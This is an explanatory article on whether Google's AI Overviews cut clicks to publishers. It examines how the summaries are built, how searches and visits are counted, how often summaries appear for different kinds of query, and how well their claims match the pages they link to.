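# AI search summaries and publisher traffic: do quick factual searches stop at Google while readers of long articles still visit?

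## What are AI search summaries, and how are visits from search counted?

An AI search summary is an answer that a language model writes and a search engine shows on its results page, normally above the links to other websites. Google's version is the AI Overview. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) reports that Google has about 90% of the world's search market, so most arguments about AI summaries and the web are in practice about AI Overviews. Google said in July 2025 that more than 2 billion people see them (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, 2026).

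Many publishers get a large part of their readers from Google's links. Publishers argue that the summaries take visits away from them, because a searcher who has already read the answer on the results page may have no reason to click a link. Google says that the summaries make searching easier, that people search more as a result, and that the links inside the summaries send them on to useful pages. Google and others also make the narrower claim that the lost visits are mostly quick ones by people who wanted a date or a score, while people who want to read something at length still open the article. Testing these claims requires attention to what is on the results page and what a study counted.

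### The results page from top to bottom

Google's guide for website owners uses "how to fix a lawn that's full of weeds" as an example search. If Google shows an AI Overview for it, the summary appears above all the other results, though Xu and colleagues found Google's own adverts above the summary on some pages. Other adverts appear in labelled slots elsewhere on the page. Since October 2024, some have also appeared inside the AI Overview, at first only on phones in the United States, as Venkatachary announced in *AI Overviews in Search are coming to more places around the world* (2024).

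When the subject is in the news, the results page may also have a carousel, a row of article headlines that the searcher swipes through. The ordinary links come next, each with a title, the name of the site and a line or two of text from the linked page. The order varies somewhat between searches, but the ordinary links generally start well down the screen.

An AI Overview usually shows only its first part, with a "Show more" button underneath. In August 2026, Google started opening some of them already expanded, which pushes the ordinary results further down, as Schwartz reported in *Google is dynamically expanding AI Overviews for some queries* (2026). The links to sources appear as small icons in the text, as cards or as a separate carousel. In *5 new ways to explore the web with generative AI in Search* (2026), Budaraju announced suggestions for further reading at the end of many answers,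 labels on links to publications the searcher subscribes to, and a preview of the linked site when a desktop user hovers over a link. Google added the preview because people hesitate to click when they don't know where a link leads.

Searchers cannot turn AI Overviews off. According to Google's *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews*, they can select a "Web" filter after each search to get a page of plain text links.

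### How Google makes an AI Overview

Google's systems first determine whether to show an AI summary. Google says they show one if it would add something to the results people already get and the systems have high confidence in its quality. They limit summaries on sensitive, explicit, dangerous or fast-changing subjects. Google does not publish the criteria or thresholds, so outsiders can learn them only by running many searches and counting how often summaries appear, as Xu and colleagues did.

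The rest of the process is better documented, because Google published a description in November 2026, which Schwartz reproduced in *Google Explains How Links Are Selected & Shown In AI Overviews* (2026). After an ordinary search, Google's systems check that the top-ranked results are relevant to the query, then pass snippets from those pages to a version of Gemini, Google's language model. The model may also run related searches, a step Google calls "query fan-out". For the weedy lawn, these might include "best herbicides for lawns" and "remove weeds without chemicals". Gemini writes its answer from the results of all these searches, and the answer gets links to pages that support it. Finally, the systems choose which links to display, weighing relevance and quality against a clear layout and a variety of sources. In this technique, generally called retrieval-augmented generation, the model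 works from documents that a search has just fetched and relies less on what it learned in training.

Because of fan-out, a publisher's page can get a link in the summary without ranking well for the words the searcher typed. Xu and colleagues found that 29.8% of the domains in AI Overviews were missing from the first page of results for the same query. They take this as a sign that Google chooses sources for summaries differently from how it ranks ordinary results. Fan-out alone could explain much of the mismatch, since each extra search has its own first page of results.

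For years before AI Overviews, Google answered questions on the results page with the featured snippet, a box near the top that quotes a passage from one website word for word and links to it. An AI Overview links to several publishers, none of whom wrote its text.

AI Mode is a separate, conversational form of Google Search. An AI answer with links to sources replaces the usual list of results, and the searcher can ask follow-up questions. AI Mode is becoming less distinct from AI Overviews, because a searcher can now expand an Overview and type a follow-up question, which opens AI Mode with the original question carried over.

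### The rollout

Google announced the summaries in 2023 as an experiment called Search Generative Experience, which people had to sign up to see. The summaries have since reached different countries at different times, so researchers have been able to compare places with and without them.

- **May 2024:** AI Overviews become part of ordinary search for everyone in the United States, as Reid announced in *Generative AI in Search* (2024).
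- **August to October 2024:** Google adds a handful of countries in August, and by October the list includes the UK, India, Japan, Indonesia, Mexico and Brazil, according to Search Engine Land's *Google expands AI Overviews to over 100 countries*. The expansion in that headline begins on October 28.
- **March 2025:** The first European Union countries follow. Budaraju (2025), in *We're bringing the helpfulness of AI Overviews to more countries in Europe*, lists Austria, Belgium, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Poland, Portugal and Spain, along with Switzerland, and at first only for signed-in adults.
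- **May 2026:** Google joins AI Overviews and AI Mode into one continuous experience worldwide, according to Google's *100 things we announced at I/O 2026* (2026). The ordinary results stay.
- **July 2026:** France gets both features, two years after the American launch, as Lellouche reported in *Google AI Overviews* (2026).

Google says AI Mode passed a billion monthly users within a year of its debut (PPC Land, 2026). But it accounted for only 6.8% of searches in October 2026, according to data from the traffic-measurement firm Similarweb cited in *Google AI Mode usage jumps 478%, driven by AI Overviews* (Goodwin, 2026). Most searches still happen on the results page with ordinary links. In November, Google made Gemini 4 Hydrogen the default model in AI Mode and began using it for the hardest AI Overview questions, according to *Google Makes Gemini 4 Hydrogen The Default Model In AI Mode*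 (Southern, 2026). So a study from 2024 describes an older and probably weaker product.

### Counting clicks and visits

Publishers earn money from visits mainly through adverts on the page, and some visitors later subscribe. Sites that review products can also earn a commission when a reader follows a link to a shop and buys something. Android Authority's *Google announces AI Overviews for Search* (2024) carries a notice about such commissions.

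Studies of AI summaries count visits in several ways, and the numbers can look contradictory when they aren't. A small example with invented figures helps. Suppose people make 1,000 searches about lawn weeds in a month, and Google shows an AI Overview on 400 of them. The trigger rate, meaning the share of searches for which a summary appears, is 40%. (On real trending searches in spring 2026, Xu and colleagues measured 13.7%.)

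An organic click is a click from the results page to an outside website through an unpaid link, whether that link is in the ordinary results or in the AI Overview. Say that without any summaries 600 of the 1,000 searches would have led to one organic click each. With the summaries in place, the 600 searches that have none carry on as before and produce 360 clicks. The 400 that do have one produce 120, half of the 240 they would have produced otherwise. That makes 480 clicks in all. The other 520 searches are zero-click searches: they end without a click to an outside website. (Studies differ on the exact rule, since somebody has to decide what to do with a person who clicks an advert or types a new query.)

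In the same example, a gardening site's page about weeds appears in the results for all 1,000 searches. Each appearance of its link is an impression, and the page's click-through rate is the share of impressions that lead to a click. Before the summaries, the page got 100 clicks, a rate of 10%. Afterwards, it still gets 60 clicks from the 600 searches without a summary, but only 30 from the 400 with one, down from 40. That loss is smaller than most pages' because the AI Overview links to this page. The page now gets 90 clicks in total, a rate of 9%.

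The site's other pages get 400 visits from searches on subjects where no summary appears. A visit from a search engine is called a search referral. The site's total search referrals have fallen from 500 to 490.

| Measure | No summaries | Summaries on 40% of 1,000 searches | Summaries on 40% of 1,200 searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks per search, where a summary appears | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Clicks per search, all searches | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
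| Total organic clicks | 600 | 480 | 576 |
| The page's click-through rate | 10% | 9% | 9% |
| The site's search referrals | 500 | 490 | 508 |

The same summaries have cut clicks by 50% on the searches where they appear, 20% across all the lawn searches, 10% to this page and 2% to this site. Any of these four correct figures could appear in a headline.

The last column shows the same month with a fifth more searches about lawns. Every rate is as low as in the column before it, yet the site gets more visits than it did before summaries. This could happen in practice because searching is growing. Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) reports that Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October 2026 that the growth rate of search queries was the highest in five years. A site's total visits can therefore hold steady while its visits per search fall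 sharply. Clicks per search can also fall without any publisher losing a visit, if the extra searches are follow-up questions that nobody would have typed before and few of them lead to a click.

Claims about search clicks also differ in what they measure. At the American launch, Reid wrote that a page linked in an AI Overview gets more clicks than it would have got as a traditional listing. This claim covers only the pages that get a link. It could be true even if total clicks fall, because an AI Overview links to a limited set of pages and pushes the ones it leaves out down the screen.

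The available figures also depend on who is counting. Publishers see arrivals in their own logs. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, publishes monthly search referrals for each article but combines Google with other search engines. Google counts impressions and clicks, and shows each site its own figures in a free tool called Search Console. On December 1, 2026, the tool began showing how many clicks came from AI features, as Southern reported in *Google Search Console Now Shows Clicks From AI Overviews & AI Mode* (2026).

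Google says that half of the sites with daily impressions in its AI features have a higher click-through rate there than in Search overall. Wilson-Beales (2026), in *Google has revealed its AI click data. Here's what I found*, checked a set of websites and found that most of them did not, though he concedes that the set was not a representative sample of the web. Impressions in the AI features had risen on every site he compared over time, and click-through rates had fallen on most. A falling rate does not by itself show that these sites lost readers. If summaries start linking to a page for searches where it never used to appear, the page will gain many impressions and a few clicks, so its rate can drop while its visits go up.

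Wilson-Beales points out that the new reports also can't show how much traffic the summaries have displaced. They record only the clicks that happened, and measuring displacement also requires knowing how many would have happened without a summary. The lawn example assumed that both groups of searches started out at 60%, so comparing 60% with 30% gave the right answer. With real searches, Google chooses which ones get a summary. If it tends to choose searches on which few people clicked even without one, the same comparison will overstate how many clicks the summaries displaced.

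## Why might a quick fact end on the results page while an in-depth article is still opened?

Whether a summary replaces a click should depend on what the searcher wants. Somebody who types "when is the next full moon" wants a date, and once it's on the screen, opening an astronomy site would only take extra time. Somebody choosing a telescope may want to know how a reviewer tested it, what went wrong, and whether the reviewer mostly looks at planets or galaxies. A paragraph on the results page can include the reviewer's verdict but has to leave out most of these details.

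The basic argument is that a sentence or two can answer a quick factual search, so visiting the site adds almost nothing. The value of an in-depth article, such as a long report, essay, review or analysis, lies in more than any one fact it contains, so people who want it still have to open it.

However, the fact that a summary can't hold everything in a long article doesn't show that people will open the article. A paragraph can't replace a long investigation into a hospital for someone who wants to read it, but many people who search for the investigation may only want to know what the reporters found. Before AI Overviews, they often had to open the article to find out.

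### Google's version

Liz Reid, the head of Google Search, argues in *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks* (2025) that for some questions, such as one about the full moon, people may be satisfied with the answer and not click further. Reid says this was already true of older features such as sports scores. On many other questions, according to Reid, people still click because they want to learn more or buy something, and they have become more likely to open in-depth reviews, original posts and first-person analysis.

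Reid also said that total organic clicks from Google to websites were "relatively stable" compared with a year earlier, and that Google was sending slightly more "quality clicks", meaning clicks after which the user doesn't quickly click back. Reid gave no figures for either claim. Pixel Envy's *Google Says A.I. Search Is Just Great* objected that Reid never explains what "relatively stable" means. Google also doesn't share how many searches it now answers fully on its own pages, according to Search Engine Land's *Google says AI is boosting Search. Yes, but…*.

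On Bloomberg's *Odd Lots* podcast in April 2026, Reid said that AI Overviews mostly cut "bounce" clicks, in which somebody opens a page, sees a fact and goes straight back. Search Engine Land's *Google's Liz Reid on AI search changes, query shifts, and AI slop* quotes Reid from the interview as saying that a person who was going to read an article for five minutes is "still interested in reading that article for five minutes".

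Reid's bounces include two kinds of visit. Some visitors find the fact and leave happy, while others see that they are on the wrong page and leave annoyed. Reid said that AI Overviews also reduce the second kind of visit, by pointing people to the right page. In an earlier interview with the *Financial Times*, which Search Engine Land also covered, Reid attributed the improvement in click quality only to there being fewer of these annoyed visitors. The difference matters to publishers because a visit to the wrong page was worth little to anyone, whereas a visitor who came for a fact got it from the publisher and probably saw an advert. A count of quick returns combines both kinds of visit. It also leaves out people who read the fact and then stop browsing, because they never click back.

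A rise in average click quality is weak evidence that people still read long articles as often as before. Suppose 100 clicks used to consist of 40 quick returns and 60 longer visits, and summaries remove 20 of the quick returns and 10 of the longer visits. The share of longer visits rises from 60% to 71%, even though their number falls by a sixth. Reid's claim that the number of quality clicks went up is stronger evidence because it refers to a count. But it combines all websites, and growth in searching could have hidden a loss of longer visits.

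### Answers on the results page before AI

When Google went public in 2004, its filings quoted co-founder Larry Page as wanting people to leave Google and reach "the right place as fast as possible". The quotation opens a *Written Statement for the Record* (2019) addressed to the leaders of a US House antitrust subcommittee. Search engineers had generally assumed that a person who clicked nothing had left unsatisfied. Within a few years, Google was also showing weather forecasts, share prices and flight information on the results page, so a missing click no longer clearly meant that.

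Li, Huffman and Tokuda, who worked at Google, argued in *Good Abandonment in Mobile and PC Internet Search* (2009) that many people who abandon a search have already found what they needed on the results page. They called this "good abandonment", meaning that the person had no need to click a result or try different words.

To estimate how often people might get what they need without clicking, the researchers examined 3,600 searches made in the United States, Japan and China in autumn 2008, none of which had led to a click or another search within 24 hours. For each one, they judged whether an ideal results page could have met the likely need. They answered yes or maybe for 54.8% of the searches on American phones, 31.8% on American PCs and 19.0% on Japanese PCs, the lowest share. These figures are deliberate upper bounds, and they cover only abandoned searches, so they don't show what share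 of all searches ended well without a click.

Li and colleagues then examined the results pages Google had returned. Of the searches that a results page could have satisfied, they judged that Google's page clearly or possibly satisfied 56% on PCs and 70% on phones. They saw the remainder as an opportunity for search engines to answer more questions directly, and warned that "driving more clicks is not always a success". Williams, Kiseleva and colleagues noted in *Is This Your Final Answer?* (2016) that answers about weather, flights and currencies were by then common on phones.

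Some of the searches that the Google researchers sorted by hand look like the split Reid describes. "Taxi fare nyc from la guardia" needed only a short answer, though the results page didn't have one then. The researchers put "how to ace an amazon phone interview" in the other group because the searcher would need to read more than a snippet could hold. But an AI Overview is longer than a snippet, and interview advice fits easily into a few paragraphs. Google's example of the weedy lawn is also a how-to question. So some searches that needed a visit in 2008 may not need one now. Google chose an easy case with the full moon, which a 2008 results page could have answered.

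Google expanded its direct answers with the Knowledge Graph, a database of facts that it curates, and with featured snippets. Both were unusually bad for CelebrityNetWorth.com, which Brian Warner started in 2008 to estimate how much money famous people have. At its height, the site had 12 staff. In 2014, Google emailed to ask for the site's data for free to use in the Knowledge Graph, according to The Outline's *How Google eats a business whole*. Warner refused. The site's pages explain how it arrives at its estimates, but most people just want the number.

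Warner said that Google began showing a featured snippet for each of the 25,000 celebrities in the database anyway in February 2016. He had planted a few entries for friends who weren't famous, and Google showed those too. In January 2017 the site's traffic was 65% lower than a year earlier, and Warner told The Outline that he had laid off half his staff.

The snippets were probably not the only cause. In a 2020 report on competition in digital markets, U.S. House of Representatives staff described a 50% overnight drop in traffic, which they attributed to both the answer boxes and ranking changes that moved the site from the top of the results to the middle of the second page. The lower ranking alone could have lost the site many visits. The better evidence that the snippets reduced traffic is from 2017, when Google seemed to stop showing them for lesser-known celebrities and the site's traffic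 partly recovered.

Warner (2025) now makes a similar complaint about AI Overviews in *Operation OVERVIEW*, writing that they show his figures but link to other sites that took them from him. To prove it, he changed the net worths of eight celebrities to numbers that spell "OVERVIEW" when A is 1 and B is 2, so he could watch for them in Google's answers. If he is right about the links, a summary can give most readers the fact they wanted without sending even the curious few to the site that worked it out.

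The CelebrityNetWorth case is good evidence that fact lookups are vulnerable, but it is weak evidence about in-depth articles, since few of the site's visitors seem to have come to read. The same House report includes an intermediate case, in which the lyrics site Genius complained that Google was showing lyrics copied from its pages in a box above the results. Google's chief executive replied that the company licenses lyrics from others. Someone looking up a song may well want the full lyrics, which are longer than a single fact but still fit in the box.

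### How a summary could bring visits

Showing part of a publisher's work can also bring the publisher readers. Economists studied this effect earlier with news aggregators, sites that collect headlines and extracts from many publishers. Some people read only the aggregator, while others find a story they hadn't known about and click to read more. Two disputes over payment let researchers measure which group has the larger effect on publishers' traffic.

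Google removed stories by the Associated Press, an American news agency, from Google News between late December 2009 and February 2010, while Yahoo! News kept them. Chiou and Tucker (2017), in *Content Aggregation by Platforms*, compared where users of the two services went next. After the removal, 28% fewer Google News users went on to a news site, relative to Yahoo! News users. Visits to Google News stayed steady, which they took as a sign that people had not been using it only to scan. They compared the size of the effect with earlier studies, including Athey and Mobius (2012), which found that people consumed 26% to 30% more content after adopting a new technology.

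Google had removed the text of AP stories as well as links. These stories were typically shortened versions of articles from the agency's member newspapers, and people could read them in full on Google's site. A reader could finish the AP's account of Michigan's economic troubles there and then open the *Detroit News* for a longer one. The lost visits were mainly to local news sites and to national ones with a reputation for quality, which had the most to add to a short agency story. This is probably the best precedent for Google's view of AI Overviews, but these readers had come to browse the news. The AP stories also came with links to related coverage, so it isn't clear whether the text or the links led people to other sites.

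The second dispute was in Spain, where Google closed Google News in December 2014 after the country imposed a fee on links, as infojustice explained. In *What Do News Aggregators Do?*, Calzada and Gil (2020) compared Spanish news outlets with French and Italian ones and found that daily visits to the Spanish outlets fell by 8% to 14%. On balance, the aggregator had been bringing readers to publishers.

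An AI Overview may work differently from a news aggregator, because it is meant to answer the searcher's question, while a headline leaves most of the story behind the link. Also, users lost a page full of links when Google News closed in Spain, but a searcher who isn't shown an AI Overview still gets the ordinary results, and gets them higher up the screen. To bring publishers extra visits, an Overview has to lead people to pages they would have missed in those results, interest them in something they hadn't planned to read about, or prompt searches they wouldn't otherwise have made. The extra searches in query fan-out make the first of these possible, but we can't tell from the aggregator studies how often any of them happens.

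### Long pages and quick questions

Even if people who want depth still click, long articles could lose visitors, because a 4,000-word article may get most of its search visits from people who want one line of it. A short page can also meet a need that no summary does, such as when someone facing an operation wants to read a patient's 300-word account of having had it.

The numbers in this example are invented. Two articles about the same actor are each 4,000 words long, and each gets 1,000 search visits a month. One is a biography, where 800 visitors want the actor's age, height or spouse and 200 want to read the life story. The other is a critical essay on the actor's films, where 100 visitors want a detail and 900 want to read the essay. Suppose AI summaries remove half the visits by people who want a detail and 5% of the visits by people who want to read.

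| Illustrative monthly search visits | Biography | Essay |
|---|---|---|
| Before: want a detail | 800 | 100 |
| Before: want to read | 200 | 900 |
| After: want a detail | 400 | 50 |
| After: want to read | 190 | 855 |
| Visits lost | 410 (41%) | 95 (9.5%) |

The biography loses more than four times as many visits as the essay, although the articles are equally long and the summaries affect each kind of visitor the same way for both articles. Someone who grouped articles by word count would put these two together and conclude that long articles had lost 25% of their search visits, although neither article lost that share.

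If people who want a detail stay for 20 seconds and people who want to read stay for six minutes, the biography's average visit lengthens from 88 seconds to about 130. Its publisher could truthfully say that visitors from search were more engaged than before, even though there were 41% fewer of them and slightly fewer people read the article. The total time people spend on the page falls by only 13%, so the loss looks much smaller in minutes than in visits.

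Real visitors are harder to sort by what they wanted. Some people who arrive for the actor's age start reading and stay, and an AI Overview that supplies the age removes that chance. Researchers can guess what somebody wanted from the words of the search or the time spent on the page, but either guess can be wrong. A 20-second visit might be a successful fact lookup or a would-be reader stopped by a paywall. The Google researchers who defined good abandonment had trouble with this too. While watching a basketball game, one of them searched for "iupui" to find out which university the team represented, and got the name from the results page. Under their own rules, they would have classed this as a search for the university's website.

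### Three predictions

If the argument for the split is right, three things should be true:

1. Losses concentrate in fact lookups. Where a summary appears, clicks should fall steeply on searches that a sentence or two can satisfy, and hardly at all on searches by people who want more. A similar fall on both would count against the argument.
2. The lost visits are the brief ones. If Google stopped showing the summaries, the visits that came back should mostly last a few seconds. A rising average can't establish this, for the reasons above. It takes a count of the longer visits with and without summaries, and a field experiment like that of Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, is the most direct way to get one.
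3. In-depth articles hold their search visits. They should get about as many as they would have had without summaries. Traffic figures for different types of article bear on this, provided that changes in ranking or in the news don't explain the difference. This prediction can fail even if the other two hold. In the example, 400 of the 410 visits that the biography lost were brief fact lookups, just as Google would expect, and it still lost 41% of its visits from search.

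## Which searches get an AI summary, and what does it give the searcher?

An AI Overview can take clicks only from searches on which it appears. In the field experiment by Agarwal and Sen, it took nearly 40% of organic clicks on those searches. Google shows AI Overviews for requests for an explanation, such as "why does the moon have phases", at least as often as for requests for a fact, such as "when is the next full moon". If it showed them only for requests for a fact, in-depth articles would be fairly safe whatever their readers wanted.

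### Trending searches in spring 2026

The most detailed count comes from Xu and colleagues at Washington University in St. Louis. Every day from March 13 to April 21, 2026, they collected the searches trending in the United States in 19 subject categories from Google's public Trends site. A program entered each search into Google from a server in Virginia, using a fresh browser each time so that browsing history could not affect the results. When an AI Overview appeared, the program clicked "Show more", saved the full text and its links, and fetched the linked pages.

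They ran 55,393 searches and got an AI Overview on 7,583 of them, or 13.7%. Many searches trended on several days, and giving each distinct search equal weight raises the rate to 16.0%. Neither figure is a good estimate for Google as a whole, because these were trending searches. Interest in them had jumped, often because something had just happened, and 51% were about sport and another 15% about entertainment. Comparisons within the data are more useful than the overall rate.

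Wording made a very large difference. An AI Overview appeared on 64.7% of searches that began with a question word and on 9.5% of the rest. The rate also varied a lot between question words:

| First word | Searches | With an AI Overview |
|---|---|---|
| how | 535 | 84.3% |
| why | 139 | 73.4% |
| when | 431 | 72.6% |
| where | 1,092 | 65.5% |
| what | 663 | 60.6% |
| who | 353 | 47.9% |
| did | 211 | 39.8% |

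Xu and colleagues conclude that open-ended questions trigger summaries most reliably and closed factual ones less often. The rates for "who" and "did" support this, but the rate for "when" doesn't. "When" questions usually ask for a date, yet they got a summary about as often as "why" questions. "How" questions don't all ask for explanations either, since "how old is" asks for a number. Summaries appeared for 82% of "how" and "why" questions combined, and for 64% of "who", "when" and "where" questions. Requests for explanations therefore get summaries more often, but a fact lookup phrased as a question is also likely to get one.

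Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026) give a cleaner comparison in *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, for which they ran 11,500 searches in December 2025. Google showed an AI Overview for 94.6% of 1,000 questions from a Reddit-based collection of requests for complex explanations, such as what determines whether a phosphorylated protein is on or off. It showed one for 86.2% of another 1,000 questions, which were mostly short and factual, such as when somebody made the first cell phone call. When the researchers cut the factual questions down to keywords ("first cell phone call"), the rate fell only to 76.5%.

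That last result suggests that phrasing a search as a question alone raises the chance of an AI summary by about ten percentage points, far less than the 55-point gap between questions and other searches in the trending data. Most of that gap probably comes from what people were looking for. A trending search that isn't a question is often just the name of a team or a show, so Google has no specific question to answer.

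Google's choice of when to show a summary therefore doesn't protect in-depth articles. A long explainer about proteins is, if anything, more likely to appear below a summary than a page of dates is. If people who want depth still click, it must be because of how they respond to the summary.

Longer searches also get summaries more often. In the trending data, 3.4% of two-word searches got a summary, compared with 58.1% of searches of six words or more. Questions tend to be long, but that doesn't fully explain the difference, because 38.7% of non-questions of six words or more also got a summary.

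AI summaries appeared on 46.1% of searches about hobbies and leisure, 39.9% about science, 26.6% about health, 9.8% about sport and 7.5% about politics. Xu and colleagues see the low figure for politics as a sign of undisclosed editorial choices at Google, which says it limits summaries on sensitive topics. They may be partly right, but Grossman and colleagues got a summary on 93.8% of searches for what a named American politician is known for. The trending political searches were probably about the day's news, so Google may have been avoiding news more than politics.

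### Breaking news

Grossman and colleagues also tested searches trending in December 2025, and 8.1% got a summary. The rate was 4.8% for searches that had started trending within the past five days and 12.7% for older ones. In March 2026, the search-tracking firm NewzDash found summaries on 5.38% of searches about breaking news and major headlines, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Overviews Show Less Often For Breaking News* (2026). NewzDash's rates for other topics were 14.40% for national news, 38.23% for technology and 60.51% for health. MediaPost quoted an example from Define Media Group in which a search for "iran war" brought up Google's Top Stories carousel of headlines but no AI Overview.

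A news report therefore gets at least a few days in which most searches on its subject lead to ordinary headlines, while an explainer on a settled subject gets no such period. Xu and colleagues' rate rose around two planned events, to 22.3% on March 16, around the Oscars, and 32.1% on April 2, around the launch of the Artemis II Moon mission. Perhaps this was because, unlike with surprises, many pages about those events already existed and people were asking when they would start.

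Google seems to be showing AI summaries for more news searches. Search Engine Roundtable's *AI Overviews Showing For Breaking News More Often And Above Top Stories* (2026) gave examples from March, when summaries about the baseball pitcher Gerrit Cole and the carmaker Rivian pushed the headlines down the page. In July, Google began adding Top Stories links to many news-related AI Overviews. In *Google adds Top Stories links to many news-related AI summaries* (2026), Tobitt took this as a sign that Google was summarising more breaking news. NewzDash found that 11% of the American Top Stories carousels it tracked for breaking news and major headlines were inside an AI Overview, as were 35% of those for entertainment. These are shares of carousels, so they don't measure how often a news search gets a summary.

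### Why other estimates are so different

Published trigger rates run from 14% to 97%. Most of the spread comes from whose searches the researchers used and when they ran them.

Some studies used people's own searches. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) draws on the browsing records of 900 American adults in March 2025. Pew reran their searches in April to see which ones produced a summary, so a summary in its data isn't always one the person saw. Agarwal and Sen used a browser extension that recorded each results page as it loaded, including the summaries that the extension then hid from some users.

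Other studies assembled a list of searches to test. *The Rise of AI Search* (Aral, Li and Zuo, 2026) sampled searches from nine public datasets. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (Hu and colleagues, 2025) covered only searches about baby care and pregnancy. *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* (2026) tested 499 searches in English. The commercial trackers Similarweb and Semrush publish running estimates of how often AI summaries appear. Search Engine Roundtable compared these estimates in *Almost Half Of Google Searches Have AI Overviews & Climbing* (2026).

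| Source | Searches | When | With a summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Trending, United States | March–April 2026 | 13.7% |
| Pew Research Center | Real searches by 900 adults | March 2025 | 18% |
| Agarwal and Sen | Real searches by desktop Chrome users | January–February 2026 | about 42% |
| Similarweb | Commercial tracker | July 2026 | about 43% |
| Semrush | Commercial tracker | July 2026 | about 48% |
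| Grossman and colleagues | Public collection of real searches | December 2025 | 51.5% |
| Aral and colleagues | Nine datasets, mostly questions | August–September 2025, United States | 67% |
| Hu and colleagues | Baby care and pregnancy | Published 2025 | 84% |
| *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* | 499 searches in English | Published 2026 | 97.0% |

How often AI summaries appear depends heavily on how many of the searches are questions. Pew found a summary on 60% of searches that began with a question word, close to the 64.7% that Xu and colleagues measured a year later, although the two studies' overall rates differ. Only 8% of the trending searches in Xu and colleagues' study were questions. If half had been, and the rates for questions and other searches had stayed the same, summaries would have appeared on 37% of all the searches.

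The list that Aral and colleagues used is much less like ordinary searching. Of its 11,372 entries, 10,077 came from three question collections, one of which contains questions posted on Quora that people may never have typed into Google. Applying the trending rates to a list with that share of questions would give about 58%, which closes most of the gap to 67%. Agarwal and Sen also suggest that their own figure is lower because of the choice of searches.

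The list is useful for measuring change. Aral and colleagues ran the same searches in October and November 2024 and again in 2025, eventually covering 243 countries and collecting 2.8 million results. In the United States, the share of searches with an AI Overview rose from 42% to 67%. A change in people's search habits can't explain this rise, because the searches were identical. In the seven countries that had AI Overviews in both years, the 2025 rates were 74% for questions, 45% for statements and 15% for navigational searches, which are attempts to reach a particular site.

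The share of Covid searches with a summary rose from 1% to 66%, the most striking change Aral and colleagues found. They link it to Donald Trump's order in January 2025 ending federal efforts against online misinformation. Google may well have responded to the new politics, but measurements taken most of a year apart can't show when the change happened or why. Summaries also spread on subjects without that political history, such as shopping, where they became about three times as common.

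AI Overviews may also be spreading to navigational searches. The search-data company Ahrefs checked searches for 100 global brand names every week from July to September. Search Engine Journal's *AI Overviews Have Spread To Most Big-Brand Searches* reports that the number with an AI Overview rose from 5 to 63, though two of the July results were unusable. Someone who types a brand name probably wants the brand's own site, so a summary may prevent few clicks. This kind of growth would raise the overall share of searches with a summary without much effect on publishers.

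Probably 40% to 50% of ordinary searches in 2026 get an AI summary, since the figures from the user panel and both trackers fall in that range. The panel is also an imperfect sample, because it consisted of paid survey participants in the United States who used Chrome on a desktop computer. Pew's figure of 18% is from a year earlier, and Similarweb's figure rose from about 15% to 43%.

### What a searcher who doesn't click receives

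The median summary in Pew's data had 67 words, and the longest had 369. The summaries that Xu and colleagues saved in full made about 13 factual claims each. That is far more than a date or a score but far less than a long article. Someone who asks why something happened gets an outline of the explanation, which may be all they wanted.

Summaries in the trending data linked to between one and 32 pages, with a median of eight. The most-linked sites were YouTube, Wikipedia, Facebook, Instagram and *USA Today*. A searcher may not see all of these links. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026), the academic version of Pew's study, reports that in April 2025 a desktop page highlighted at most three sources until the user asked for more, and a phone might not display any.

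Xu and colleagues scored the sources from 0 to 1 by combining several ratings of news sites' credibility. Pages linked in the summaries averaged 0.732, compared with 0.611 for all links on the first page of results. Half of those first-page links went to social media and video platforms, compared with 14% of the links in the summaries. However, the top three ordinary results scored slightly higher than the summary's sources for the same search, and people are most likely to click on results near the top. The summaries also linked to some domains that were missing from the first page (29.8% of all linked domains), and these scored a little higher on average than the linked domains that did appear there.

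Aral and colleagues, however, found more low-credibility sources in AI summaries than in ordinary results. They used different searches and a coarser rating, which sorts sites into a few broad classes. Xu and colleagues could score only 60% of the links in the summaries and 49% of those on the first page, so neither study settles which has the more credible sources.

To check the summaries against their sources, Xu and colleagues had a language model, Grok 4.1 Fast, split each summary into single claims and compare every claim with the text of the linked pages. Those pages supported 89.0% of the 98,020 claims. Most of the other 11.0% were claims that no linked page mentioned (7.0% of all claims). Another 2.7% contradicted a linked page, and on the remaining 1.4% the linked pages disagreed with one another. One summary described the Artemis II spacecraft as orbiting the Moon, but a linked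 page explained that it would only loop around it. Every claim had support in 42% of the summaries, and fewer than half of the claims did in 2.7%.

Whether a source supports a claim doesn't settle whether the claim is true. Grossman and colleagues searched for "who won jake paul or anthony joshua" before the two had boxed, and the AI Overview named Paul as the winner. It linked to several sources, but the only one that had announced a win for Paul was a satirical sports account on Facebook. A count of clicks can't distinguish a searcher who reads that answer and closes the page from one who does the same after reading a correct answer.

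The 11.0% is itself uncertain, for reasons that pull in both directions:

- **Missing pages.** The program didn't read links to social media and video sites. If those pages supported every doubtful claim in the summaries that linked to them, the unsupported share would fall to about 5.3%.
- **Changing pages.** Only 48% of claims in the climate category had support, largely because weather pages had updated their temperatures before the program read them.
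- **A small human check.** Two graduate students reviewed 100 of the model's verdicts, 20 for each of its five labels, and agreed with 98. In both mistakes, the model had been too generous. But 20 verdicts are very few for the "clear" label, which covers 85% of all claims. If one in 20 of the claims that the model passed really lacked support, the unsupported share would be about 15%.

Health had the highest share of supported claims, at 94.8%. Google also seems to filter out some bad summaries. Hu and colleagues found AI Overviews on baby care and pregnancy that Google had written but suppressed. Of these, 16% had little to do with the search, compared with about 1% of the visible ones.

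When a trending search was repeated on a later day, Google made the same decision about whether to show an AI Overview 96% of the time. But when one appeared on both days, the text was identical in only 0.06% of cases. The linked pages mostly changed too, so a publisher linked one day may not be linked the next.

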